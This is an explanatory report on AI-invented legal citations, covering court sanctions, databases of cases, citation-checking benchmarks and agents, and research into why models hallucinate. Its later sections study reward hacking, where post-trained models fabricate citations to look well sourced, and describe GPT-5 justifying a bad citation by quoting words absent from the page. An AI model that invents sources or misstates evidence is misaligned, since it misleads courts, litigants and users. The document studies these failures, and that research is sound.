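Developers no longer have to build the copying step themselves. Anthropic's documentation describes a feature for its Claude models that splits supplied documents into sentences and lets the model attach citations to its claims. The model outputs pointers in a fixed format, and the software extracts the cited text from the documents. Anthropic guarantees that every pointer refers to a location that exists in a supplied document.

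The software developer Simon Willison connects this feature with Yeung's design and points out that developers still have to find and supply the relevant passages. If they supply an outdated statute, the feature will quote it exactly.

Developers pay for slightly more input when they use the feature, but the extracted quotations don't count as output. The feature can't be combined with Anthropic's option for forcing answers into a fixed data format, so a program that needs both must make separate requests.

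Splitting a text into sentences does not suit every reference system. The sentence in Ephesians 2:8–9 crosses a verse boundary, so a pointer to it would include text from both verses. Developers can instead supply each verse or statutory subsection as its own block, which the feature leaves intact. They also need a list that matches the block numbers to the canonical references.

PDFs of court opinions have a similar problem because the feature numbers pages by their position in the file. If a file starts on page 762 of a reporter, the feature will cite page 767 as page 6. A lawyer needs the printed page number for the pincite, so the developer has to convert the feature's number. The feature also can't cite a scanned PDF unless the file contains extractable text.

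The guarantee does not cover the claim next to the citation. If Claude attributed Linden's promise in *Bragg* to the court and cited the sentence about it, the pointer would be valid and the quotation exact, but the attribution would be wrong. Only a reader who opened the citation would see that Linden had made the promise.

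## Checking the citations in court filings

Software that copies quotations from a source protects only the people who use it. Many others draft court papers with an ordinary chatbot and leave the checking to the opposing lawyer, a law clerk or the judge. The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's lawsuit against an airline. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. He wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'", and appeals courts now quote this line to other lawyers, according to Hicks (2026) in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*.

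The court imposed the $5,000 penalty for more than the fake cases. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, points out that the court also found the lawyers had consciously avoided the truth and made misleading statements.

### How many cases there are

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, has kept a public database of such cases since April 2025. At the end of 2025 it held an estimated 712 decisions from around the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By October 2026 it listed 2,203, as Demir reports, including 1,264 from 2026. In 933 of the 2,203, someone had cited a real authority for a claim it does not support.

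The total number of cases reached 2,334 by November 23, but new cases are becoming rarer. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives Charlotin's counts for 2026: 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in nearly eight weeks of the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools.

Part of the decline may come from a delay in counting. The four figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 decisions from before 2026, yet the database held about 712 when 2025 ended. Charlotin must have found about 230 of the older decisions after that, and he will probably find more from recent months. But the fourth quarter would end with only about 200 cases at its current pace, so a delay is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

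The errors may also be getting harder to notice. According to *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026), the Fifth Circuit observed in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law.

Most of the people in the database represented themselves. Of the 1,492 American entries Vaquill counted in October, 885 involve self-represented litigants and 587 involve lawyers. The entries with lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Only 117 of the 587 include the name of the AI tool. About half of those list ChatGPT or another GPT model, and 30 to 40 list a product sold to lawyers.

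Two of the entries from April 2026 name LexisNexis products. One records seven fabricated cases and the other records three. The named products may not be the source of these errors, which would be a serious failure for tools that search a real database. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a lawyer listed two legal research products among her sources, and the court did not determine which had produced the false material.

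### Sanctions and proposed rules

Most fines are small. Vaquill found a dollar figure in 158 of the American entries involving lawyers, and the median was $3,000. The largest was $110,204, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. A filing in that case removed the fake cases but kept the statements of law that went with them, which the court called a coverup.

Courts tend to punish evasion more than the original mistake. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, the Ninth Circuit fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. The court said it might have been more lenient if they had disclosed their use of AI and apologized when they corrected the filing. Some lawyers repeat the error even after a warning. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who promised not to do it again and then cited nonexistent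 cases in the next sentence.

The errors also affect people who had no part in them. In May 2026 the Supreme Court of Georgia vacated a trial court's order in *Payne v. State* because of false citations, and Charlotin's database lists both the prosecutor and the judge as users of AI. A Quebec court annulled an arbitration award because the arbitrator had relied on nonexistent authorities.

California already requires its courts to adopt policies on generative AI, according to Demir. The State Bar of California has also proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. Under a Texas proposal, anyone who signs a filing would represent that it contains no fabricated citations, quotations or holdings. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), one state has already changed its court rules to require verification of cited authorities.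 The Fifth Circuit considered requiring a certificate about AI use but decided against it.

### Why the database gives no error rate

The database can't be used to calculate an error rate because it gives neither the number of false citations nor the number of citations checked. It covers decisions in which a court discussed AI use in more than a passing reference and found or implied that someone had relied on false material. Charlotin also includes some decisions in which AI use remained an allegation. An entry may involve one false citation or nine, and the outcome may be a warning or a fine. Lee (2026) reports in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that a British list, which reached 100 cases in October, also mixes suspected cases with confirmed ones.

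The entries don't include errors that nobody noticed or AI-written filings that were accurate. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, from a company that sells software to law firms, compares about 955 American entries with some 40 million cases filed since January 2023, a rate of one in 41,000. Clio warns that many errors probably went unnoticed. Most of the 40 million cases may also contain no AI-written brief, so the rate is a poor measure of the risk for someone who uses a chatbot to write one.

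A better estimate would start from a sample of filings chosen regardless of whether anyone had complained about them. Yin (2026) did something similar for science in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checking 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimating that 146,932 citations from 2025 alone were hallucinated. Court filings are harder to sample because PACER, the official system for federal court records, charges by the page.

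### Five kinds of planted error

To check every citation, courts and lawyers will need help from programs. Liu and colleagues built LePhantomCite, a collection of 1,300 short texts, to test such programs. The collection includes 1,000 excerpts from the pre-ChatGPT appeal briefs described earlier, and the researchers planted errors in half of these excerpts. They based the five types of error on mistakes in real filings that courts had discussed.

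| Error | How the researchers made it | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent citation | invented a reporter and chose random numbers | 133 S. Ct. 1017 became 446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183 | 158 |
| Mismatched case name | used the name or citation of another real case | *Cinel v. Connick*, 15 F.3d 1338, became *Boone v. Vinson*, 15 F.3d 1338 | 189 |
| Incorrect pincite | chose an earlier page of the same opinion | 830 F.3d at 514 became 830 F.3d at 511 | 177 |
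| Misquotation | replaced one or two words with synonyms | "falls within those carve-outs" became "resides within those exclusions" | 167 |
| Misrepresentation | changed what the court supposedly held | a rule based on the D.C. Revitalization Act became one based on the Eighth Amendment | 416 |

The other 300 texts are the holdings from Dahl's study that the researchers had checked by hand, and they account for about 258 of the 416 misrepresentations.

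The same false citation or name appears throughout a brief, so a program cannot find it by comparing two mentions of the same case. Each altered citation has only one error, but an invented case in a real filing may have a false name, page and quotation, which gives a checker several chances to catch it.

Some planted errors are easier to detect than real ones. The California Reporter has no fourth series, so anyone who knows the reporters can reject the example in the first row. An invented case such as *SolarFlare Technologies v. Armstrong*, 656 F.3d 262, is harder to reject because its citation uses a real reporter and a plausible volume. The planted misquotations are probably harder to detect than many real ones, because they substitute a synonym, which is harder to spot than a wholly invented sentence.

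### How the agent searches

Liu and colleagues tested each model both without search and as an agent, a program that lets a model use tools and decide what to do next. The agent works through an excerpt like this:

1. The model lists the citations, quotations and claimed holdings, and marks each one as pending.
2. It chooses one of eight actions. It can look up a citation in CourtListener, search CourtListener or the web by keyword, open an opinion, search within it, read selected lines, take notes or reason.
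3. After each action, it updates its list and marks items as correct or hallucinated when it has enough evidence.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has finished or has taken 30 steps. It then returns the passages it considers false.

One brief cites *Walters v. Benedict College*, 2006 WL 644442. GPT-5 looked up this Westlaw number in CourtListener but did not find it. It then searched the web and found a federal court document that cites the case with the same number. A Google Scholar search found nothing, but GPT-5 correctly concluded that the case was real and missing from the free databases.

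A program that relied on the first lookup would have raised a false alarm. But a citation in another document is only indirect proof, since lawyers can copy one another's mistakes. Fake citations also appear in the opinions of judges who condemn them, and UNC Law Library describes how Westlaw and Lexis now mark these citations. Someone searching the web carelessly could find a fake case in such an opinion and mistake it for a real one.

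### GPT-5 and Claude Code

The test used 390 of the texts. Liu and colleagues also tried Claude Code, Anthropic's agent program, with the 2026 model Opus 4.8. Claude Code had access to CourtListener and the web but did not use the researchers' search loop.

| System | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without search | 58.2% | 36.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 as an agent | 84.4% | 40.8% | 55.0% |
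| Gemini 2.5 Flash without search | 43.5% | 25.3% | 32.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as an agent | 66.9% | 16.9% | 27.0% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 62.8% | 76.1% | 68.8% |

The published percentages fit a test with 314 errors. GPT-5's agent caught 265 of them and raised about 385 false alarms, or one per text. Claude Code caught about 197 and raised about 62 false alarms, or one for every six texts.

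Claude Code has the higher F1 score because F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, but users may value one more than the other. A lawyer checking a brief before filing it might accept many false alarms to find another 68 errors. A judge who orders lawyers to explain every flagged citation would want far fewer false alarms. The comparison also does not show which model is better at checking citations, because the two systems used different prompts and search methods.

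Search tools improved recall for all five models that Liu and colleagues tested with and without them, but lowered F1 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and the small Qwen3-8B. These two models found more of the errors but also wrongly flagged many more good citations.

| Error | GPT-5 agent recall | Claude Code recall | Gemini 2.5 Flash agent recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent citation | 100% | 93.5% | 100% |
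| Mismatched case name | 100% | 83.8% | 100% |
| Incorrect pincite | 52.8% | 3.6% | 18.9% |
| Misquotation | 95.2% | 71.7% | 78.6% |
| Misrepresentation | 83.2% | 66.4% | 60.3% |

The figures in the table come from the current version of the paper. An earlier blog post by Liu and colleagues reported 18.2% for GPT-5 on pincites and 82.6% on misquotations. Claude Code's 3.6% has a margin of error of 14 points, but its overall recall is consistent with a figure that low.

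GPT-5 caught every nonexistent citation, but the test had only about 31 of them, so its long-run miss rate could still be nearly 10%. Some were also very easy to catch, as the example from the California Reporter shows.

Of the 49 errors that GPT-5 missed, 18 were in texts where it ran out of steps before checking them. Another 15 came from unreliable behaviour, such as stopping early or returning an answer in the wrong format. GPT-5 also wasted steps in about 40% of the texts by looking up the same citation more than once, usually after failing to find it the first time. A better search program could therefore raise recall even with the same model.

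Checking whole briefs would take more steps. The texts contain 3.5 citations on average, and GPT-5 needed about 15 steps per text. The longest brief in the collection has more than 1,000 citations on 193 pages. At the same rate, it would take over 4,000 steps, although repeated citations would reduce that number.

### Missing page numbers and missing cases

Free copies of opinions often lack the page breaks that pincites depend on. Of the opinions the agents retrieved, 19.9% had no usable text or no page numbers. One brief quotes *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter* at pages 608–09 of volume 130 of the Supreme Court Reporter. CourtListener had the opinion as the Court first released it, without the reporter's page numbers. GPT-5 could confirm the quoted words, but it could not confirm their location until a web search at step 28 found other documents that gave the pages.

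In the blog post, Liu and colleagues attributed the poor pincite results to lack of access and not to the models. The newer results only partly support this. GPT-5 caught over half of the wrong pincites and Claude Code hardly any, although both could search CourtListener and the web. Some of GPT-5's catches may be luck, because a flag on a wrong pincite counts as correct whatever the reason for it, and a model that flags many citations will catch some by accident.

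A model can also flag a real citation as hallucinated because the case is missing from a database. The test included 132 real citations with no match in CourtListener. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as hallucinated, GPT-5 25.0% and Claude Code about 11%. GPT-5 confirmed 40 through other sources and left 33 undecided. Claude Code often searched for the case itself instead of its Westlaw or Lexis number, which avoided false alarms but meant that a real case with a wrong number could pass.

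People who represent themselves are the least likely to have access to Westlaw or Lexis, where a single search can cost up to $100, so they are the most likely to need a free checker. Canada has a free central database, CanLII, and one tribunal there wrote that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". However, CanLII did not allow AI agents to use it when Liu and colleagues wrote their blog post.

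None of the five error types covers a case that a later court has overturned. In a test by the legal AI company Harvey, even the strongest models sometimes wrote briefs that relied on decisions that courts had set aside. The free databases do not help much, because CourtListener does not show whether a case is still good law. Hicks reports that the Free Law Project is building a free citator, which would show this, and is testing it against a benchmark made with more than 80 volunteer legal experts.

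### When the case and the page are real

Even a checker with access to every opinion and page number would have to decide whether the cited page supports the claim. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) tested this step separately. Each model received a paragraph with one marked citation, along with the cited text. If the citation had a pincite, the model saw only the cited page or pages. It had to answer yes or no to whether the text supported the claim, and explain why.

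Verma used about 2,000 citations from court opinions and 750 from legal briefs, and limited the test to citations that directly support a legal claim. To create false ones, he altered real citations in three ways:

- The easy version replaced the case with one from an unrelated document.
- The medium version replaced it with another case cited earlier in the same opinion. The briefs lacked the earlier text needed for this version.
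- The hard version kept the case and changed only the page.

The models caught 93% to 100% of the easy errors and 74% to 93% of the medium ones. On the hard ones, recall was 37% to 61% for court opinions and 52% to 83% for briefs. The table shows six of the 14 model configurations.

| Model | Opinions: wrong pages caught | Opinions: good citations flagged | Briefs: wrong pages caught | Briefs: good citations flagged |
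|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 4.1% | 54.0% | 5.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.3% | 7.7% | 64.6% | 18.6% |
| GPT-5 | 55.5% | 11.6% | 77.0% | 14.4% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 59.8% | 13.1% | 82.0% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% | 11.0% | 82.7% | 11.9% |
| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 34.9% | 79.6% | 50.8% |

GPT-4o caught the most wrong pages in opinions, but it also flagged a third of the correct citations there and half of those in briefs. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the fewest false alarms and caught the fewest errors. Newer models were not always better. GPT-5 caught more wrong pages than GPT-4.1, but GPT-5.4 without reasoning caught fewer than GPT-5. Letting GPT-5.4 reason at length raised its recall by 11 points on opinions and 18 on briefs, and slightly reduced its false alarms.

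In one hard example, the citation pointed to page 371 of *In re Donald J. Trump Casino Securities Litigation* instead of page 364. The paragraph quoted a rule that courts must analyze statements in context, but page 371 is about competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5, which was meant to catch false quotations, accepted the citation and justified this by quoting a sentence about context that does not appear on the page.

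GPT-5 gave similar explanations for about two-thirds of the wrong pages it accepted, claiming that the page expressly stated something it did not. Verma concludes that the models often accept a page that is merely on the right topic. In 92% of the hard errors that involved a quotation and that GPT-5 missed, the quoted words were not on the page. An ordinary text search that allowed for brackets and omissions would have found these mismatches.

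Verma also tried a stricter prompt that told the models to look for the quoted words and ignore mere similarity of topic. Every model then caught more wrong pages but also flagged more good citations. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, false alarms on opinions rose from 12% to 36%.

The labels are imperfect. Three legal analysts judged 23 citations from each collection and agreed with the labels 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs. Some altered pages may still support the claim, in which case a model that accepted them was right. Some of the original citations may also be wrong, as LePhantomCite's human errors suggest, so a few of the flags counted as false alarms may be correct.

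Citing the wrong page of the right case is also a fairly mild error, because a reader may find the support a few pages away. The misrepresentations in court filings are often more serious, with no support anywhere in the opinion, and Verma's scores do not measure how many of those a model would catch. His small additional experiments suggest that models are even worse at noticing when a writer has cited a case that criticizes or distinguishes the one it should support.

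### What an alarm means

Half of the texts from briefs in LePhantomCite contain planted errors. In ordinary filings, false citations should be much rarer, and more of the alarms will be false. The share of alarms that are right depends on recall (r), the share of good citations that the checker flags (f), and the share of all citations that are false (p):

share of alarms that are right = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

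If 5% of 1,000 citations are false, there are 50 false citations and 950 good ones. The 5% is an assumption, since nobody knows the true figure. The example also assumes that all 50 errors are as hard to catch as Verma's wrong pages and that the models perform as they did on his briefs.

| Checker | False citations caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right | False citations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
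| Claude Opus 4.6 | 27 | 51 | 34% | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, stricter prompt | 39 | 67 | 36% | 11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41 | 113 | 27% | 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, stricter prompt | 45 | 181 | 20% | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 40 | 483 | 8% | 10 |

With every checker in the table, most alarms are false. With the ordinary prompt, Gemini flagged 11.9% of good citations, and it would have to flag only 4.4% for half of its alarms to be right. The stricter prompt made its alarms less reliable, as Verma found in general, but with Claude Opus 4.6 it caught 12 more errors and made the alarms slightly more reliable.

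Gemini's flags can save work even though only 27% of them are right. Someone who reads the 154 citations it flags will find 41 of the 50 false ones. The remaining 846 contain nine, so about 1% of the citations that pass are false, compared with 5% before the check. But a flag alone does not justify accusing a lawyer of misconduct.

Gemini's alarms are more likely to be correct when there is already reason to suspect a filing. If 1% of a careful lawyer's citations are false, about 7% of Gemini's alarms will be correct. If a judge has already found an invented case in a brief and 30% of the brief's citations are false, about 75% of the alarms will be correct.

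## Why models invent references

A checker can find a false citation after a model has written it, but preventing false citations requires knowing what causes them. The training text may never have contained the right reference, or the model may have learned the reference but be unable to recall it. In either case the model could decline to give a reference, so an explanation must also cover why it guesses instead.

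### Facts that appear only once

A base model has only learned to predict text. Developers turn it into an assistant through further training, called post-training. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that a base model that predicts text well will make some false statements even if its training text contains no errors.

The proof relies on an old method for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose a training collection mentions court decisions and their citations a million times, and 200,000 of those mentions are the only one of their case. This share, 20%, is called the singleton rate, and it is a good estimate of the chance that the next mention in similar text would be of a case the collection lacks.

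A base model imitates its training text, so it writes citations about as often as they appear there. For roughly a fifth of them, it has never seen the right citation and has to guess the volume and page, so it will almost always be wrong. The model can memorize the cases it saw only once, but their number indicates how many other cases are missing from the training text.

With at least 99% probability, the error rate has this lower limit:

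error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the singleton rate, m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures poor calibration. With a million examples, the third term is about 0.12. If m is very large and δ is zero, a singleton rate of 20% then guarantees an error rate of at least about 8%. With 100 million examples, this minimum rises to about 18.5%.

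The last term, δ, compares the total probability a model gives to its more likely answers with how often those answers occur in the training text. Training on text prediction tends to keep δ small, because if the two differed, rescaling the probabilities would improve the predictions. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would match the training text poorly and have a large δ. The limit therefore applies to well-calibrated base models and not necessarily to finished assistants. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the paper, points out that hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can abstain.

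### John 3:16 and an obscure appeal

The web contains many copies of every Bible verse. The singleton rate for verses is therefore close to zero, and so is the lower limit it sets on errors. The misquotations of Obadiah must have other causes, such as mixing translations.

An appeal from 1994 that later courts rarely cite fits much better. Its citation may appear in the training text once or not at all, and nobody can work out the volume and page from the facts of the case. The Federal Reporter's third series has more than a million pages, so m is huge and 2/m is practically zero. A yes-or-no question, by contrast, has only one wrong answer, so 2/m equals 2 and the formula is useless.

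But many published opinions appear in several databases, and later opinions cite them. The formula gives no reason why a model would get these citations wrong, so it can't explain every false citation. It also assumes that people ask about cases in the same proportions as the training text mentions them, which Dahl and colleagues' random sample did not do.

The proof assumes that each correct answer is random and unrelated to the others. Case citations nearly fit this assumption, although the year of a decision narrows down the volume. Verse numbers do not fit it because they run in sequence, so a model that has learned John 3 in order can work out which verse follows 3:16.

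Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved an earlier version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which opens with the problem of references to nonexistent articles. The proof assumes that each document contains one statement, that the training text is true, that false statements far outnumber true ones, and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true.

Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, object to the last assumption because it would make discovery almost impossible for a model, yet science makes some untested ideas more plausible than others. They trained models on chemical and genetic data with different shares of facts that appeared once, and found that a higher share led to more correct predictions of results absent from the training data. Such guesses still produce errors. If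 a model's plausible candidates each have an even chance of being true, it will produce about one falsehood for every discovery. The objection matters less for case citations, because little makes one page number more plausible than another.

*Innovation* (2026) also points out that one form of the earlier version's limit becomes meaningless when the training collection is too large relative to the number of unseen statements. Avoiding this requires a further assumption about how likely the unseen statements are to occur.

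### Why guessing pays

Post-training could teach a model to admit that it does not know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined score answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right is worth 0.01 points on average, so a model gets the best score by always guessing. Developers who want high scores will favour models that guess. Search does not remove this incentive, because guessing still scores better than abstaining when a search finds nothing.

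Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns one point, and "I don't know" earns none. If a model has a probability p of being right, its average score for answering is:

average score = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 0.9/0.1 = 9 points. A model with 80% confidence in a citation would lose a point on average by giving it (0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1). At 95% confidence it would gain half a point on average, and at 90% it would break even.

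The rule can reverse a ranking, as with the two models from the introduction to abstention. One answered all 100 questions and got 65 right, and the other answered 60 and got 54 right.

| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Model that answers all 100 | Model that answers 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 65 | 54 |
| 50% | 1 | 30 | 48 |
| 75% | 3 | −40 | 36 |
| 90% | 9 | −250 | 0 |

The paper gives a cost of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.

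A later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature*. The argument shows that these tests reward guessing, but it doesn't show how much of the guessing they cause. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions as a base model and less so after reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training that uses rewards. This fits the argument but doesn't show that test scores caused the change.

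### A preregistered test of reward hacking

Naboulsi (2026) tested a related explanation in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* Reward hacking means scoring well on a substitute for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself. Here the goal is an answer with real sources, and the substitute is an answer that looks well sourced. Naboulsi registered the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting any answers, which made it harder to adjust them to fit the results.

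The 900 questions are split equally among US federal case law, science and medicine. In each field, a third are about well-known works, a third are about real but rarely cited works, and a third have no real work to cite. A model that invents references only because it can't retrieve the right ones should behave similarly on the last two groups. Naboulsi predicted that if reward hacking was responsible, post-training would increase fabrication most on the rarely cited works.

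The main test used 12 open models in three families. Two families start from Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and add the Tülu 3 post-training. The third is OLMo 2 13B. Each family has a base model and three later versions, called checkpoints: one trained to imitate example answers, one also trained on comparisons of better and worse answers, and the final release.

Every model answered each question with four prompts:

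- the question alone
- a request for at least two academic citations
- permission to admit uncertainty, with a warning not to guess
- a request for at least three detailed paragraphs, with no mention of sources

The last prompt shows whether models invent more references merely because they write more. In total, the models wrote 43,200 answers with 40,840 citations.

### Which citations were real

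Programs first looked up the citations in databases of scientific papers and in CourtListener. This left more than a third unresolved.

| Stage | Real | Fabricated | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database lookup | 21.7% | 42.9% | 35.4% |
| After review by a language model | 51% | 45% | 4% |

The lookup results were too unreliable to use on their own. They agreed with human labels on only 46% of a sample of 50 citations, and the true share of fabricated citations could have been anywhere from 43% to 78%, depending on how many of the unverifiable ones were fabricated. A language model with web search therefore reviewed every citation that the lookup had not confirmed. Naboulsi also checked 20 of the citations marked "real" by hand and found that 8 were fabricated, so the model reviewed most of the "real" citations too.

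Almost all the citations that remained unverifiable were legal. Of the legal citations, 9.4% were unverifiable, compared with less than 0.2% of the others. The main analysis left out answers whose only citations were unverifiable, which removed just 355 answers. Naboulsi repeated the analysis counting every unverifiable citation as fabricated, and none of the conclusions changed.

Mistakes by the reviewing model are a bigger problem. It could not search CourtListener and often accepted a legal citation after a single search. It may have confirmed that a case existed without checking the volume and page, so its 31% fabrication rate for legal citations is probably too low. In a separate check of 150 citations, it caught 78% of the fabricated ones, and 78% of those it flagged were fabricated. Naboulsi alone labelled the citations. The differences between models are therefore more trustworthy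 than the exact rates. The study also did not measure misrepresentation, because the reviewing model was instructed to ignore whether a source supported the claim.

### Post-trained models cite much more

For obscure works, the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% in the final releases. But the share also rose steeply for the other questions, so the main prediction failed. With 12 models, the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the size Naboulsi had planned for. Adding three more models raised that chance to 83%, and the result was still negative.

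The base models rarely cited anything. OLMo 2's base model gave a citation in 5.3% of its answers, compared with 76% for the final release. The last column of the table, calculated from Naboulsi's figures, counts only the answers that contain a citation.

| Model family, base → final | Answers with a citation | Answers with a fabricated citation | Share of citing answers with a fabricated citation |
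|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 21% → 80% | 9% → 53% | 44% → 65% |
| Tülu 3 70B | 19% → 84% | 9% → 41% | 48% → 48% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 5% → 76% | 3% → 49% | 62% → 63% |

In two of the three families, an answer with citations was about as likely to contain a fabricated one before post-training as after. After post-training, these models invented more references mainly because they cited more. The low rates for base models don't contradict Kalai and colleagues' lower limit, because base models often invented references when they did cite something.

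Most of the increase came in the first stage of post-training. For OLMo 2, the share of answers with a fabricated citation rose from 3% to 34% in that stage and was 49% after each of the next two. In the first stage, a model learns to imitate example answers and isn't yet rewarded for its own, so rewards can't directly explain that part of the increase. However, people may have chosen the example answers because those answers looked well sourced.

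### What happens when a prompt asks for citations

Naboulsi's clearest result comes from changing the prompt but not the model. The table gives the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation.

| Models | Question alone | Citations requested |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| Post-trained | 34.2% | 73.7% |

Asking for a long answer raised the post-trained models' rate to only about 45%, so length does not explain most of the effect. Adding three models, for a total of 15, barely changed the increase for post-trained models. The decrease for base models was less consistent, and one of the added base models, Qwen2.5-72B, rose from 48% to 72%.

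The effect was largest for legal questions. Across the 12 original models, including the base models, the fabrication rate rose from 18% to 54% in law, from 39% to 48% in science and from 44% to 54% in medicine. A lawyer who tells a chatbot to "cite relevant cases" makes a similar request, although Naboulsi's prompt asked for academic citations even when the question was about law. Telling the models they could admit uncertainty reduced fabrication in all three fields.

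Another experiment tested whether a careless grader would reward this behaviour. Naboulsi trained a simple program to choose between answers using only the number of citations, their format, and whether the author and publication names looked plausible. It chose answers from OLMo 2's final release over those from the base model in 86% of pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, that fell to 52%, about chance, so the program was rewarding the number of citations rather than convincing details.

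| Registered hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| Post-training increases fabrication most on obscure works | not supported |
| Asking for citations increases fabrication more in post-trained models than in base models | supported |
| The prompt effect also appears in closed commercial models | not tested |
| A 70B model's internal activity distinguishes fabricated citations from real ones | not tested, but an 8B model met the threshold |
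| A grader that sees only surface features prefers post-trained models | supported |

Naboulsi concludes that fake citations may be a form of reward hacking but that the study does not prove it. Post-training also makes models better at following instructions, and a model that tries to supply two citations without having them will invent some. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to change the rewards during training and see whether fabrication changes. The results do not cover the strongest models of 2026, since the largest model tested has 72 billion parameters.

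### Familiar names can suppress a refusal

Research on models' internal activity suggests why they decline some questions and guess on others. In 2025, researchers traced features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. Features are patterns of internal activity that correspond to particular ideas. Those that lead to a refusal appeared to be active by default when someone asked the assistant a question, and features for familiar people and topics suppressed them.

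When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model responded that it could not find a sports figure of that name. For Michael Jordan, it answered "Basketball". When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features in the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport.

The same mechanism can produce a false reference. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. When asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it declined to answer. Karpathy's name was apparently familiar enough to weaken the refusal, even though the model could not name one of his papers. When the researchers suppressed the familiarity features enough, the model declined the Karpathy question too. These effects required unusually large changes, and strengthening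 the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan. This is therefore only part of the mechanism.

*Do I Know This Entity?*, from 2025, found similar signals. Changing them could make a model refuse questions about people or films it recognized, or invent facts about ones it did not. The researchers found the signals in a base model, but changing them also affected refusals in the chat version, so post-training seems to have reused an existing mechanism for recognizing names.

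Legal questions could trigger the same error. A model trained on thousands of pages about car searches may treat a question about them as familiar, even if it can't recall a suitable New Jersey case. But neither experiment tested case citations.

A related experiment in Naboulsi's study used a simple classifier to read the internal activity of Tülu 3 8B while the model processed citations it had written. Given one fabricated and one real citation, the classifier could pick out the fabricated one about 89% of the time. A classifier trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance. The first classifier may have detected how familiar the cited names were, so its success does not show that the model recognizes its own inventions as false.

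### Not stored, or stored but not recalled

A model can also fail to produce a fact it has stored. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the missing name or date and asked it to supply the rest, either by continuing the text or by answering a question. To test recall, they asked about the fact in both directions without the passage, for example where Oasis played its first show and which band played its first show at the Boardwalk club.

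By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them without extra reasoning, and 11% or 12% with it.

Rare facts were harder to recall than to store. The table shows Gemini 3 Pro's results, using visits to a Wikipedia page as a measure of how well known its facts are.

| Facts from | Stored | Recalled without extra reasoning, if stored |
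|---|---|---|
| The most visited fifth of pages | 99.5% | 84.6% |
| The least visited fifth of pages | 94.5% | 63.3% |

The definitions exaggerate the gap between storage and recall. A fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two tests, but as recalled only if the model answered all four recall questions correctly. A model that had an independent 90% chance of getting each test or question right would appear to have stored 99% of the facts and recalled only 66%. The definitions can't fully explain the difference between well-known and rare facts, because the same rules applied to both.

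In models designed to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of the facts they had not stored. More reasoning may therefore be enough to recover a reference that a model has stored, but finding one it has not stored usually requires a search.

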